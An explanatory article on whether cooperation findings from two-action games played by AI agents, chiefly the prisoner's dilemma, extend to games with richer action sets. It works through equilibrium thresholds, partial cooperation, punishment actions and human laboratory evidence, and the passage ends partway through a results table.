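# Do cooperation results from games with few actions carry over to richer settings? Evidence from studies of AI agents

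## What a simplified action set is and what is inferred from it

In game theory, an agent's action set is the list of moves it can make at one decision. A seller's action set may contain every price down to the cent, and a negotiator's may contain any message it could send. Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents often replace such a set with a much smaller one, usually "cooperate" and "defect" and sometimes a handful of prices. This makes an experiment easier to run and interpret, but it leaves open whether agents that cooperate in the small game would also cooperate if they had more actions to choose from.

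A common design has two language models play each other for ten rounds. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two identically configured models choose C or D in each round, with points that depended on the pair of choices. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, also used ten rounds for one part of a battery of 38 games. In that part, the model received the rules and the record of earlier rounds, and was asked to answer with one of two letters. Affonso motivates the work with agents that negotiate contracts, procure supplies and settle disputes, and draws implications for negotiations and joint ventures, but acknowledges that the pattern in the results remains untested in natural-language negotiation. An agent that negotiates or bids has to settle on a figure, a clause or a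 concession, and it is not obvious what ten choices between two letters show about how it will do so.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the discount-factor test

The two-action game in these studies is nearly always the prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A player who defects against a cooperator receives the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Affonso uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting therefore earns 5 instead of 3 against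 a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments with people, put all such games on one scale. They subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe the whole game:

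- g = (T − R) / (R − P), the gain from defecting on a cooperator
- ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector

Affonso's payoffs give g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, which are double Affonso's and make the same game. They also tested versions with every payoff multiplied by 0.1 or by 10. Scaling does not change g or ℓ, so any change in behaviour must come from the size of the numbers rather than the strategic structure.

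In a single round, a player who cares only about its own points should defect. Repetition can change this, because each player can answer today's defection tomorrow. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Experimenters usually produce it by announcing a fixed probability that another round will follow. Now suppose that the other player follows grim trigger, the strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates against it earns

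R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T once. From then on the other side defects, the best reply is to defect too, and the payoff is P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives the basic test:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), or in the normalised form δ ≥ g / (1 + g).

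If δ meets the threshold, two players who both follow grim trigger are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, since the comparison is the same after any run of unbroken cooperation. The threat is also credible, because once both sides are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping. No other punishment would deter defection better, because a player can always secure at least P by defecting. With Affonso's payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half.

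This test leaves out the loss ℓ because it assumes that the other player will start by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette also discuss a stricter test for a less certain player, who expects the other side to follow grim trigger with probability one half and otherwise always defect. Grim trigger is then at least as good as constant defection if δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ), which is 0.6 for Affonso's payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give thresholds of one half for the first test and two thirds for the second. Its probability of another round was 0.8, which meets both. Mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium of its repeated game, as it is at any δ. The tests show where cooperation is possible or fairly safe, but not whether agents will cooperate.

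### Two kinds of AI agent

Most of the evidence concerns either learning algorithms or language models. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning starts without a strategy and adjusts its choices by trial and error over many rounds. A language-model agent reads a written description of the situation and produces text, which a program converts into a move.

In a tabular learning algorithm, the action set is part of the agent, which stores a value for each listed action and cannot represent any other. A language model can write anything, so the restriction has to come from the prompt and the program that reads the reply. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the model has to answer with exactly one character. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a simulation that allows one retry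 when it cannot parse a reply, then records "defect" if the second reply also fails. This rule keeps failed runs in the data, but it also counts a formatting error as a choice to defect. In a negotiation, the other side could ask what an unclear message meant.

Applying a result to a richer setting therefore means different things for learning algorithms and language models. Tewolde and colleagues point out that experimenters must build a learning agent for one particular kind of game, whereas the same language model can play any game described to it. For learning algorithms, a regularity in how the learning procedure behaves might carry over to a newly trained agent. A language model can itself move from the small game to the large one, so an experimenter can observe the same agent in both.

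### Other simplifications that come with a small action set

Games with few actions are usually simplified in other ways too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry treats extra moves, extra players, the various kinds of repetition, and transparency between players as separate variations on the game, and there are good reasons to do so.

A game with only two actions can still have an enormous number of strategies, because a strategy specifies which action to take after every possible history. Each round of a two-player, two-action game can end in four ways, so there are 4 possible histories before round two and 16 before round three. Over ten rounds, a strategy must specify an action at 349,525 points, which gives 2 to the power of 349,525 possible strategies. If the game has no fixed end, there are infinitely many. Limiting memory shrinks the strategy set. An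 agent that reacts only to the previous round has 32 deterministic strategies, each made up of an opening action and a reply to each of the four outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models the last three rounds, which limits the available strategies without changing the actions.

The number of players is also separate from the number of actions. Huynh and colleagues moved from the prisoner's dilemma to a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put 10 points into a common pool, which is then multiplied and shared equally. The payoffs and the record of play become more complicated, but each player still has two actions, contribute or keep. A change in cooperation between the two games therefore could not show the effect of a larger action set.

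Whether players know which round is last matters even more for the theory. Affonso's prompt states that there will be ten rounds. In the tenth, nobody can punish a defection, so a player who cares only about points will defect. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The discount-factor test therefore does not cover this design. Under Tewolde and colleagues' 0.8 chance of continuing, the expected length is only five rounds, but cooperation can be an equilibrium because no round is known to be the last. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a 99% chance of another round, which makes the expected length a hundred rounds.

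Players in these games usually also know all the payoffs and see every past move. Bidders in an auction often do not know what the object is worth to their rivals, and sellers may see their own sales but not a competitor's price.

The wording tends to be abstract. Affonso labels the options with randomly drawn letter pairs, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses blue and yellow, so that the name of the game or the move does not steer the answer. But neutral labels can be mixed up. In Huynh and colleagues' paper, the baseline payoff table makes Option B the defecting move, while the text says it is Option A. If this error reached the analysis, it would invert every cooperation rate. The action set can also stay small when the wording and talk are rich. In *Skill Issue* (2026), players exchange free-form messages, in which they may promise or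 deceive, and then must choose between "Cooperate" and "Defect". *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) instead uses numerical bids, but its runs last only ten rounds.

Comparisons between games often change several of these features together. Tewolde and colleagues' set of games includes the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the player who names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. This game has four actions while the prisoner's dilemma has two, but it also requires more reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best move whatever the other player does. In the traveler's dilemma, the best reply to $5 is $4 and the best reply to $4 is $3, so a player arrives at $2 only after several steps of reasoning about the other's reasoning. If a model behaves differently in the two games, the number of actions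 or the extra reasoning could explain the difference.

### The inference from the small game to the large one

The step from C and D to bidding or bargaining is an argument with two premises:

1. Agents of this kind cooperate in the small game.
2. The small game keeps whatever drives cooperation in the large one.
3. So agents of this kind will cooperate in the large game.

An experiment can establish the first premise only for the models, prompts and payoffs it used. Ye and colleagues treat every simulation as one of many reasonable configurations and argue that a claim should cover only the configurations that support it. The claim that language models cooperate is therefore already a generalisation, even when it is only about the simple game.

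The second premise matters more, and whether it holds depends on why the agents cooperated. If they cooperated because each stood to lose future points if the other retaliated, the large game must also let each agent notice a defection and respond to it. With two actions, every defection is complete and easy to see. In a larger game, defection can be partial. A seller can undercut by a cent, and in continuous versions of the dilemma, such as the one Sreenivas and Rao (2019) used for simulated agents in *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents*, a player can cooperate at any level from 0 to 1. If a model instead cooperated because its training favours any option named "cooperate", that cause is absent from a bidding form, which has no such option. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) briefly reviews work on economic games and also finds it unclear what a language model's behaviour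 in such a game is evidence of.

The conclusion follows only if the large game also adds nothing that works against cooperation. It might keep everything that drove cooperation in the small game but add, for example, a way to cheat that is more profitable or harder to detect. A finding of defection is no safer to extend, since agents that defect when the choice is all-or-nothing might cooperate partially if they could.

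### Transfer of level, direction and mechanism

The conclusion that agents "will cooperate there" can mean three different things:

- Transfer of level: the rate of cooperation is the same in both settings.
- Transfer of direction: a change in conditions, such as a higher chance of another round, raises or lowers cooperation in both.
- Transfer of mechanism: agents cooperate for the same reason in both.

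The most literal inference is that the level of cooperation carries over to the richer setting, but this is also the hardest to make sense of. A cooperation rate of 60% in the prisoner's dilemma means that players chose to cooperate in six rounds out of ten. When players set a price or divide money, someone must first decide which amounts count as cooperative, and the comparison depends on that decision. A weaker inference is that the direction of an effect carries over. A regulator who wants to know whether longer contracts make collusion more likely can use a result that gets the direction right even if the percentages are far off.

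A similar average rate of cooperation in a small game and a large one is little evidence that players make their decisions in the same way in both. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when comparing people with language models. It compares them on the average rate of cooperation, its spread across individuals and the rule by which each player responds to its neighbours, because a match in the first need not bring a match in the others.

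Even in a small game, it is hard to tell why an agent chooses its moves. Huynh and colleagues try to infer this by matching sequences of moves to known strategies, such as always cooperating and tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. But two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, as do two unconditional cooperators or two grim triggers, which cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. These strategies can be told apart only if someone defects. Ye and colleagues' design helps with this by including fixed opponents, such as one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Identifying the strategy still doesn't fully explain why the model uses it, because a model may play tit-for-tat after working out the long-run payoffs or because tit-for-tat is praised in its training text.

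An agent's reason for cooperating matters when conditions change. Affonso separates cooperation as an end in itself from cooperation that serves to keep the other side cooperating. The two look alike in the middle of a game but differ in a round that both players know is the last. Cooperation levels can also differ between settings even when the mechanism is the same. Two agents may weigh retaliation the same way in a simplified game and a richer one, yet cooperate less in the richer one because they gain more by cheating there.

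### The case for small games

Small games make it easy to tell whether a move was a defection, because the incentives are explicit. Their equilibria are also known, so experimenters can compare behaviour with them. Dal Bó and Fréchette defend the prisoner's dilemma as the simplest form of the tension between self-interest and cooperation. Ye and colleagues chose it because its fixed actions, payoffs and length let them change one feature of a prompt and hold the rest constant. In an open negotiation, the same change might also alter the topic, the length of the talks and the meaning of an offer.

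Games with few actions are also easy to replicate, and results from different laboratories can be combined. Dal Bó and Fréchette could pool 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers because three numbers, g, ℓ and δ, were enough to describe each of the 32 treatments, whereas no comparable description exists for a conversation about a supply contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of a well-known result for games with any finite number of actions and players. Players can sustain a combination of actions in the repeated game if it gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does, another round is likely enough, and everyone can see past moves. The prisoner's dilemma is one example, but future punishment can also support present cooperation in games with more than two actions. The theorem shows that such equilibria exist but doesn't establish which equilibria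 real agents reach.

Simple games used to test language models may already appear in their training data, a problem with no close counterpart in learning algorithms trained from scratch. The prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that it is overrepresented in that data. A model may therefore reproduce a textbook answer to a familiar payoff table, whereas a negotiation over delivery dates has no such table.

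## What added actions do to the possible equilibria

The discount-factor test compares what a player earns while both sides cooperate, what it earns in the round when it defects, and what it earns after the other side retaliates. An added action can change any of these payoffs by offering an intermediate level of cooperation, a more profitable way to defect, or a different punishment. A larger action set can therefore make cooperation easier or harder to sustain, or have no effect.

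### Partial cooperation

The simplest way to enlarge the prisoner's dilemma is to let players choose how much to cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, have each player pick a level σ between 0 (full defection) and 1 (full cooperation). In the normalised game for two players, a player who picks σ₁ against a partner who picks σ₂ earns

σ₁[σ₂ − (1 − σ₂)ℓ] + (1 − σ₁)σ₂(1 + g).

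Each player's payoff is the average of the four payoffs in the original game, weighted by the two players' cooperation levels. A player who picks 0.5 cooperates halfway rather than choosing at random between full cooperation and defection, and the partner can see that level. The change is a refinement because it adds actions between the existing ones and leaves the extreme actions and their payoffs fixed.

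In a single round, 0 is still the best choice whatever the partner does, because moving from 0 to 1 changes a player's payoff by −σ₂g − (1 − σ₂)ℓ, which is always negative. Suppose, then, that both players plan to choose the same level σ in every round, and to choose 0 for ever if anyone falls short of it. The relevant payoffs per round are:

- σ[1 + (1 − σ)(g − ℓ)] if both choose σ
- σ(1 + g) for a player who drops to 0 while the other stays at σ
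- 0 if both choose 0

As before, the threshold is the gain from defecting divided by the difference between the defector's payoff and the punishment payoff. The common factor σ cancels, which leaves

δ ≥ [ℓ + σ(g − ℓ)] / (1 + g).

At σ = 1 this is g / (1 + g), the threshold of the two-action game. Full cooperation therefore requires exactly as much patience as it did before the refinement. For lower levels, the answer depends on whether g or ℓ is larger. Martínez-Martínez and Normann compare three cases, which they call neutral, defensive and offensive:

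| Payoffs | Threshold at level σ | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Payoff to each if both choose 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, ℓ = 1 (neutral) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| g = 1, ℓ = 2 (defensive) | 1 − σ/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| g = 2, ℓ = 1 (offensive) | (1 + σ)/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The last column shows why. Halving the level of cooperation always halves what a defector can earn. With neutral payoffs it also halves what the cooperators earn, so the comparison between the two does not change. With defensive payoffs, two players who each cooperate halfway keep only a quarter of the benefit of full cooperation, so they have less to lose by defecting. With offensive payoffs they keep three quarters, so less patient players can sustain partial cooperation. The payoffs that Sreenivas and Rao gave their simulated agents (g = 1, ℓ = 0.5) also make partial cooperation easier to sustain than full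 cooperation. The threshold is 3/8 at σ = 0.5 and 1/2 at σ = 1.

With offensive payoffs and δ = 0.55, two players cannot sustain full cooperation, which requires δ of at least 0.67, but they can both cooperate at any level up to 0.65, where each earns about 0.88 per round. Players with only C and D can also avoid constant defection by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects and then swapping. The player whose turn it is to cooperate loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3, and each averages 1 per round, as much as under full cooperation. *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022) likewise notes that players with binary choices can cooperate partially by alternating over time. Here, finer levels add a way for both players to cooperate partially in the same round, without having to settle whose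 turn it is.

### Better ways to cheat

In the continuous dilemma, the most profitable way to cheat is to drop to 0, which was already possible with two actions. Other added actions create a more profitable way to cheat. In the traveler's dilemma with a $2 bonus, the player who names the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. If both name the same price, both receive it.

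If the only permitted prices are $2 and $5, two players who both name $5 have no reason to change, even in a single round. Each earns $5, while undercutting to $2 would earn $4. If $4 is also permitted, undercutting to $4 earns $6. With all four whole-dollar prices from $2 to $5 available, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to name $2. The players can then sustain $5 only if the game is repeated, and grim trigger supports this only if δ is at least (6 − 5) / (6 − 2), or 1/4.

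This is also a refinement, since $2 and $5 remain available with the same payoffs. But it makes cooperation harder, because agents can now gain by undercutting slightly, which the short list of prices didn't allow. Agents that hold a high price when the next lower one is far below it may be doing so because of that gap.

### Milder punishments and additional equilibria

Partial cooperation can also serve as a milder punishment than grim trigger. Camera and colleagues define a "lenient" strategy in which players cooperate fully until someone falls short, then drop to a lower positive level, ε. They drop to zero only if someone falls below ε.

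With neutral payoffs, a player who defects against this strategy earns 2 once and then ε per round, instead of 1 per round. Full cooperation is at least as good if

1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2 + δε / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1 / (2 − ε).

If ε is 0, this threshold is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. If ε is 0.5, it rises to 2/3 because the milder punishment deters less, but the players also lose less if a mistake triggers the punishment. Players with two actions can also soften a punishment by making it shorter. Two rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62.

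Intermediate actions therefore aren't needed for leniency or partial cooperation, but they greatly increase the number of ways to arrange either. Camera and colleagues study a helping game in which partners alternate between giving and receiving. The giver has 6 points, and in the simplest version each point given is worth 2.5 to the receiver. Grim trigger supports any constant gift if δ is at least 1/2.5, or 0.4. Players who can give only 0 or 6 points have one constant level of cooperation to settle on, while players who can give in half-point steps have twelve, eleven of which leave everyone worse off than giving 6. In the continuous dilemma with neutral payoffs and δ of at least 1/2, every level of cooperation above 0 is an equilibrium.

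The theory does not determine which of these equilibria players will reach. Tewolde and colleagues proved a version of the folk theorem. In the theorem's general form, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, concludes that claiming a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in such a game means little, since practically any behaviour does. An equilibrium analysis of a richer game can therefore rule out some outcomes, but it rarely predicts a rate of cooperation.

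The added equilibria are worse in theory, but they may attract players who would otherwise defect. In the helping game, a player who gives all 6 points earns nothing in that round. Camera and colleagues suggest that some people might reject any strategy that leaves them with nothing, even for one round. Such players have to defect if they can only give 0 or 6. Giving 3 would leave them 3 points, the same as a receiver gets from a partner who gives nothing. It is also attractive as the middle of the range.

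### Strategic uncertainty

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, a player may avoid it because the partner might not cooperate. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. The stricter of the two tests that Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss is a common way to measure it. Adding up what each strategy earns against the two equally likely partners shows that grim trigger is at least as good as constant defection if

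1 / (1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, or δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (g + ℓ + 1).

This second threshold, δ*, is 2/3 for neutral payoffs and 3/4 for both defensive and offensive payoffs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann extended the dilemma to larger groups while holding the basic threshold constant. With neutral payoffs, adding a third player leaves the basic threshold at 1/2 but raises δ* from 2/3 to 0.8, because one defector is enough to trigger the punishment.

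It might seem that partial cooperation reduces this risk, since a player who cooperates at 0.5 loses only half as much to a defector. But if the players never go beyond 0.5, they may also gain less. The same calculation for a constant level σ gives

δ* = [2ℓ + σ(g − ℓ)] / (g + ℓ + 1).

With neutral payoffs this is 2/3 at every level, so cooperating halfway forever is no safer relative to what it can earn. With offensive payoffs it falls to 0.625 at σ = 0.5, and with defensive payoffs it rises to 0.875.

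This measure considers only two kinds of partner, one that cooperates at the expected level and one that always defects. It still omits a risk created by the larger action set, which is that two willing cooperators may expect different levels of cooperation. If one chooses 0.6 and the other expects 0.8, a strict trigger strategy treats the lower choice as a defection.

### Building trust gradually

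Intermediate levels reduce risk more if players start with a low one and raise it over time, because the possible loss comes early, when little is at stake, and most of the gain comes later. Martínez-Martínez and Normann call this approach gradualism and trace its theory to work by Sobel, Kranton and Watson.

Suppose payoffs are neutral and a player with δ = 0.6 meets a partner who is either equally patient or certain to defect. If the player has to start with full cooperation, cooperating beats constant defection only if the probability of a patient partner is at least 2/3. Suppose instead that patient players raise their cooperation levels from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1 in every later round, and stop cooperating if the other side falls short. Two patient players then earn a discounted total of about 0.86 each, and a patient player who meets a defector loses 0.1. Starting to cooperate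 now beats constant defection if the probability of a patient partner is at least about 13%.

The schedule must rise slowly enough that an impatient partner won't pretend to be patient. If the partner's δ is 0.2, defecting in the first round earns it 0.2, whereas cooperating once and defecting in the second earns 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.18, so it defects immediately. If the schedule jumped from 0.1 straight to 1, waiting would earn 0.1 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.5, and the partner would cooperate once to defect when the stakes were higher.

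*Starting Small and Commitment* develops this idea in a model of a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is trustworthy. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow. Partners soon reveal which type they are, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at the start. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* applies similar reasoning to firms in developed countries that look for suppliers in less developed ones. Such a firm can begin with a trial order or pilot project to find out whether the supplier could handle a large one.

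Separating patient from impatient partners quickly can make it harder to keep to a slow schedule. In the numerical example, two patient players recognise each other after one round and would both gain by going straight to full cooperation. But an impatient player who expects that jump will imitate a patient one in the first round. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) studies partners who can revise their arrangement as they learn about each other, and finds that a strong renegotiation condition uniquely selects an equilibrium in which they start small.

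Watson's theory and the worry about coordination are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how players set the stakes. In his models, the partners set the stakes jointly, and then each decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the continuous dilemma, each player chooses its own level, and nobody announces a schedule. A player who wants to move from 0.2 to 0.4 has to go first or trust the other to move at the same time, and a partner who opens with 0.1 may be cautious or uncooperative. Laboratory results are mixed. Cooperation fell sharply when Martínez-Martínez and Normann offered intermediate levels, but Camera and colleagues saw it rise among strangers in some versions of the helping game. For agents that can talk before they act, agreeing on a schedule may be the easier part of cooperating.

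### A new kind of action

The actions added so far all lie between existing ones. An action of a different kind can have a much larger effect, even if there is only one of it. Consider a game with C, D and a third action, P, for "punish" (here an action, not the payoff from mutual defection). The row player's payoff comes first:

| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
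| **P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players play this game twice, know that the second round is the last, and value both rounds equally. If they have only C and D, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Both players defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first, and each earns 3 + 3 = 6.

Two players who choose P earn less than two who defect. But if one player chooses P, the other's best reply is also P, which earns 1 instead of 0. The single round now has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both choose D and one where both choose P. The players can use the worse equilibrium as a threat. Each chooses C in the first round, then D if both cooperated or P otherwise. Keeping to this plan earns 4 + 3 = 7, while defecting in the first round earns 5 + 1 = 6. The threat is credible because neither player can gain by departing from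 P alone in the second round.

With P available, the single round is no longer a social dilemma in the strict sense, since defecting is not the best reply to every action. In a ten-round version, the players can cooperate for nine rounds, choose D in the last, and earn 39 points each. With C and D alone, they would each earn 30. If both keep to the plan, neither chooses P, so an experimenter who looked only at the recorded moves might conclude that P was irrelevant and remove it, which would also remove the reason to cooperate.

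The example illustrates a folk theorem that Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* for games with a known last round. Under certain conditions, players in a long enough game can come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that are feasible in the single round and give each player at least what it could secure against the others. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains that their main condition is for every player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round. In the three-action game, these payoffs include 3 and 1. When a player has two such payoffs, the others can threaten it with its worse equilibrium towards the end of the game.

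Smith also found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It may be enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round. The others can use the difference to influence that player's behaviour near the end, which may give a second player two possible payoffs, and so on. A player whom this chain never reaches earns its unique single-round equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium of the repeated game, however long it lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma the chain cannot start, because the single round has only one equilibrium. Adding a hundred levels of cooperation between C and D does not change this, since full defection still beats all of them. The prediction for a ten-round game with a known end, such as Affonso's, would therefore still be defection throughout, whereas adding P would overturn it.

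### How the two changes interact

Intermediate levels cannot start cooperation in the dilemma with a known end, but they can make a small threat much more powerful. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats a repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", whose equilibria supply the threat. With a few discrete actions, the threat must be large enough to outweigh the temptation to defect. If players choose from a continuous range and the single round has an inefficient equilibrium, any positive threat is enough for a folk theorem.

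Suppose the neutral dilemma, without discounting, leads into a final stage with two equilibria, one of which is worse for each player by 0.1. With only C and D, defecting on a cooperator gains 1, so the threat of losing 0.1 is too small to prevent defection. With intermediate levels, defecting on a partner who cooperates at σ gains only σ, so the players can cooperate at 0.1 in the last ordinary round. In the round before, a defector would lose 0.1 from that cooperation and another 0.1 in the final stage, so the players can cooperate at 0.2. In the two rounds before that, they can cooperate at 0.4 and 0.8, with 0.8 in the earlier one, and they can cooperate fully in all earlier rounds. This result requires both the intermediate levels and the small threat.

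Communication can weaken such threats. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, point out that these equilibria may be vulnerable if the players can renegotiate. In the three-action game, after someone defects in the first round, both players would rather choose D and earn 3 than carry out the threat and earn 1. If they can agree to do so, the defector earns 5 + 3 = 8, more than the 7 from cooperating, so the threat no longer deters defection. An experiment that adds a punishment action and free conversation at the same time may therefore show no change in cooperation, even if each addition would have an effect alone.

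Adding finer levels of an existing action and adding new kinds of action therefore need separate treatment. An experiment that replaces two levels of effort with a hundred does not test what happens when an agent can also cancel the contract. Checking whether the new actions lie between the old ones is not enough either, as the $4 price in the traveler's dilemma shows. Before comparing the games, a researcher has to recalculate the equilibria of the single round, the most profitable way to cheat, and the harshest punishment that players would actually carry out.

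## Experiments with people that change only the action set

Isolating the effect of the action set requires two versions of a game that have the same payoffs at the extremes and differ only in whether players can choose actions in between. Few laboratory studies make this comparison. Many let people contribute any fraction of their money to a common pool, but Camera and colleagues point out that each study of this kind uses either two options or many, so it can't compare the two. Results from the studies that do compare them conflict on whether extra actions help or harm cooperation.

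### A slider in the prisoner's dilemma

Martínez-Martínez and Normann ran six sessions with 142 people in Düsseldorf in May 2019. In three sessions, players could only cooperate or defect. In the other three, they could also set a slider to any level in between. Each session had 21 games, and before each game the computer shuffled the players into groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Games lasted a random time that averaged 60 seconds, and players could change their choice at any moment. Their screens showed how much the group was cooperating but, in groups of more than two, not who was defecting.

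The neutral, defensive and offensive payoffs each came up in seven of the 21 games. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in every game, with or without the slider, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann did not predict which version would produce more cooperation.

With two actions, cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. Cooperation also rose over the session in small groups, by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven. With the slider, cooperation tended to fall over the session, apart from brief rises near the end in the smallest groups. Only a few pairs reached nearly full cooperation.

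The paper's main estimate of the slider's effect on the cooperation rate is −0.289. This figure applies to neutral payoffs in a hypothetical group of zero players, because the regression lets the slider's effect vary with group size, payoffs, experience and the length of the game. For a one-minute game halfway through the session, the slider reduced cooperation in pairs by an estimated 25 percentage points with neutral payoffs, 16 with defensive payoffs and 17 with offensive payoffs. In groups of nine with neutral payoffs, the estimated effect is close to zero because players in those groups hardly cooperated even with two actions.

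### Which effects survived the slider

The experiment also shows whether the conditions that affected cooperation with two actions still did so with a slider. The regression gives these effects on the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| Change in conditions | Two actions | Slider | p-value with slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more player in the group | −4.7 | −1.1 | 0.007 |
| Defensive instead of neutral payoffs | −9.1 | −0.2 | 0.847 |
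| Offensive instead of neutral payoffs | −12.3 | −5.0 | 0.143 |

All three effects were statistically significant with two actions. With the slider, larger groups still cooperated less, but the effect was about a quarter as large. The payoff effects were no longer significant.

The evidence that the payoff effect disappeared with the slider is stronger for defensive payoffs than for offensive ones. The defensive effect fell to almost nothing, and the change from the two-action version was significant. The offensive effect was still a fall of five points, and its change was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real effect in the slider sessions. When planning it, Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculated that three sessions of two-player games with two actions would have about a 75% chance of detecting a payoff effect.

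Harsher payoffs may also have had no clear effect in the slider version only because people cooperated so little there, which left little cooperation to reduce. A researcher who ran only that version might conclude that the loss from being exploited does not matter to people, when it mattered a good deal in a game where they cooperated more.

With two actions, group size mattered less under defensive payoffs than under neutral ones. Martínez-Martínez and Normann conclude that with the slider it mattered more, but this reversal seems to come from an omission in their test. The sum of coefficients they use leaves out one of the four that make up the effect. Adding the missing coefficient changes the estimate for defensive payoffs from −0.019 per extra player to −0.002, practically the same as the 0.001 for neutral payoffs.

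The slider's overall effect is also somewhat uncertain, because there were only three sessions in each condition. The two-action sessions all came first, so any difference between earlier and later participants would look like an effect of the slider. The gap between the conditions also depends on how long people played. In the regression, it widened by about half a point per game, or ten points over the session, because only the people with two actions learned to cooperate.

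### Partial gifts between partners and strangers

Camera and colleagues recruited 384 students at Chapman University for the helping game, in which players take turns giving points to each other. A quarter of the students could give only 0 or 6 points, and the rest could choose among thirteen levels in half-point steps.

The students with thirteen levels played one of three versions. In the first, every point given was worth 2.5 to the receiver. In the other two, each point was worth only 1.5, but the receiver also got a bonus of 6 if the gift was at least 1.5 (the early-bonus version) or at least 5 (the late-bonus version). In every version, the receiver got 0 from a gift of 0 and 15 from a gift of 6.

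Everyone played in fixed pairs and in groups of twelve. In the larger groups, the computer paired people at random each round and did not tell them who their partner was or how that person had behaved before. Players saw only the group's average gift. Each game lasted at least 16 rounds and then had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The last two columns of the table give the average gift in the first four games as a share of the maximum.

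| Gifts allowed | Value of a gift of 1.5 | Value of a gift of 3 | Value of a gift of 5 | Fixed pairs | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 only | – | – | – | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 13 levels, constant return | 3.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 13 levels, early bonus | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 13 levels, late bonus | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

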